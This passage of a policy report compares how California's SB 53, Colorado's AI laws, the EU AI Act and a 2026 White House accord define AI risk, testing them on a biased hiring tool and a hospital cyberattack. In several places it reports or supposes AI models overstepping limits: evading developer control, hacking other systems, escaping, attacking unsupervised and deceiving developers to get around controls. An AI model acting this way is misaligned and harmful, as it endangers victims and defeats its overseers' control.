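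The new remit goes beyond the narrow framing of 2023 by including fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute gained a criminal misuse team to work on them with the Home Office. Both are present harms, and the Bletchley Park agenda had treated fraud mostly as a social question. The remit now separates crime from unfair treatment, whether or not the harm is already happening. Meyer thought that loss of control had dropped out as well, but Kyle wrote in his letter that the danger might come from the models themselves and that Britain could not safely ignore it.

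Meyer interpreted the change as part of a British effort to align with Donald Trump's government. The timing fits, since Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement the same week. But Kyle did not give this reason, and a Labour minister who wanted more money for security work could have made the same choice without pressure from Washington.

### What the laws define

Laws based on the narrow framing tend to define their scope by a minimum amount of harm or computing power, and to place duties on a few developers before anything goes wrong. Laws based on the broad framing list protected groups and important decisions, and apply to thousands of employers, lenders and public bodies.

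| Legal term | What it covers | Minimum harm | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, California | Deaths, injuries or property loss from a listed type of incident | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Law in effect since January 2026 |
| Algorithmic discrimination, Colorado | Unlawful disadvantage based on protected traits | One person | Repealed before it took effect |
| Systemic risk, EU | Large-scale effects of the most capable general-purpose models | No figure | Duties in effect since August 2025 |
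| Risk to fundamental rights, EU | Harm from AI in listed uses, such as hiring | One person | Main duties delayed |

#### Catastrophic risk in California

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

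The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
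- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law's definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, and so incorporates the idea of uplift, the help a model adds beyond a web search. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, much as the Bletchley Park summit left out misuse by states.

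California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion are far below the 1 million deaths or $100 billion in the Delphi study of AI experts. They are also closer to each other in value. At about $10 million per life, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, half of California's financial threshold, while 1 million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, 100 times the study's.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

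The White House has proposed that federal law override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still classed this as a proposal in July 2026.

#### Algorithmic discrimination in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of AI results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait, such as age, disability, race, religion, sex or limited proficiency in English. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. Because it covers impact as well as treatment, using a tool could count as discrimination even if nobody intended it to discriminate.

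Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It applied to "high-risk" AI, which Alston & Bird (2026) describe as systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take care to prevent discrimination, assess its likelihood and tell the people affected.

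None of this took effect. Businesses complained about the burden, xAI sued, and the state attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act with reservations, signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) gives its expected effective date as 1 January 2027.

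Colorado's replacement law gives people rights over individual decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that organisations must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then correct false data and ask for a review by someone with authority to change the result, to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem.

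The new law is wider in one respect because, according to Alston & Bird, it has no exemption for small businesses that use such software. But it excludes certain uses for fraud prevention, so a system like the British welfare department's fraud model could fall outside it, even though the law covers public benefits.

#### Systemic risk and fundamental rights in the EU

The European Union's AI Act contains both framings, in separate parts. The first part covers how people use AI. It classifies a system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or decisions on public benefits, that can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and fair working conditions.

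The second part concerns the most capable general-purpose models. The act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market. That effect must come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

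On this definition, widespread discrimination by a popular chatbot could be a systemic risk. But the code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, concentrates on four risks that every signatory has to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-discrimination appears only among further examples that developers should consider. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

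The act includes both framings, but the EU put the rules on the most capable models into effect first. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the EU delayed them. Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, refers to a 16-month extension, which moves the date for hiring tools to December 2027.

### The White House accord

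On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
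2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Three of the companies had already disclosed such incidents, including four involving Anthropic's Claude models.

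These are almost exactly the subjects of the Bletchley Park summit, and Mascellino's account mentions no commitment on discrimination, jobs or inequality. The accord improves on the 2023 testing agreement by requiring someone outside the company to check the controls as well as the model. But the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The text allows that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. In the meantime, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

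The accord's emphasis matches earlier federal policy. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 enacted or proposed federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. These addressed security, system reliability and governance failures more often than most social, economic and environmental risks. The sample leaves out general laws, including the civil rights statutes that already prohibit much discrimination by software. The results also depend on a language model's classification of the documents.

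### Two cases

These rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same two hypothetical cases. In the first, a small company sells employers a hiring tool that passes 60 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 equally qualified women. In the second, criminals use a frontier model to lock the computer systems of dozens of hospitals in one attack, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries. They either direct each step themselves or give the model a target and leave it to act alone.

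| Rule | Biased hiring tool | Cyberattack directed by people | Cyberattack by an unsupervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not a catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Colorado's 2024 act, repealed | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado's new law, from 2027 | Notice, explanation and review | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | High-risk use, main duties delayed | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
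| White House accord | Not covered | Voluntary controls | Voluntary controls |

#### The hiring tool

SB 53 does not apply to the hiring tool because it isn't a frontier model. Even if the company had built it on one, a lost job is not one of the incidents the law lists, regardless of how many women are affected. The women would have to rely on other law, such as California's civil rights regulations, which have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025.

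Colorado's two laws would treat the tool differently. Under the 2024 act, the developer and the employer would have had to look for the gap between men and women and try to prevent it. Under the new law, from January 2027, a rejected woman should learn that software influenced the decision, and she can ask for a person to review it. British welfare claimants get less than this when a fraud model flags them. But the evidence of bias is in the combined 200 results, which the new law doesn't require anyone to compile. She could still sue under ordinary discrimination law if she or her lawyer could get the figures.

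The EU AI Act comes closest to dealing with the cause. The developer will have to examine the tool's training data for possible bias, document how the tool works and design it so that people can oversee it, and the employer will have to tell applicants about the tool. But the act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so the developer and regulators will have to decide how large a gap in selection rates is acceptable. Until the delayed duties apply, European applicants also depend mainly on older equality law.

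#### The cyberattack

Under California's definition, the attack on the hospitals is a catastrophic risk if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, since the damage is well above $1 billion. This is the version that most resembles loss of control. Oddly, the definition excludes the version that most resembles ordinary misuse, in which criminals direct the same attack step by step, because the clause on expert help covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

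Many attacks would fall between the two. A criminal might choose which hospitals to attack, let the model break in overnight and read the results the next morning. A court would have to decide whether that counts as meaningful supervision. If the model attacked 40 companies over a month and cost each of them $30 million, the court might also have to decide whether the attacks were a "single incident".

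The gap matters more for reporting than for prevention. Most large developers already test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, whoever is directing the model, under their own published plans. But the law requires them to report only "critical safety incidents". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and broke into other companies' systems. A similar escape would qualify only if someone was hurt, the damage reached the catastrophic thresholds, or the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

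Colorado's laws don't apply, since nobody used the model to make a decision about a patient. The EU's rules cover both versions of the attack, because cyberattacks are one of the four risks in the code of practice and neither the act nor the code requires the model to have acted alone. The developer has to assess the danger, reduce it and report serious incidents. These duties would not apply to a less capable model that did the same damage, unless the European Commission had designated it as posing a systemic risk.

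The White House accord also covers cyber risks, but without California's condition about human oversight, so on paper it covers more cyberattacks than SB 53 does. But if a company ignored its auditor's warning and released the model, the accord would not entitle the hospitals to sue the company or the government to fine it.
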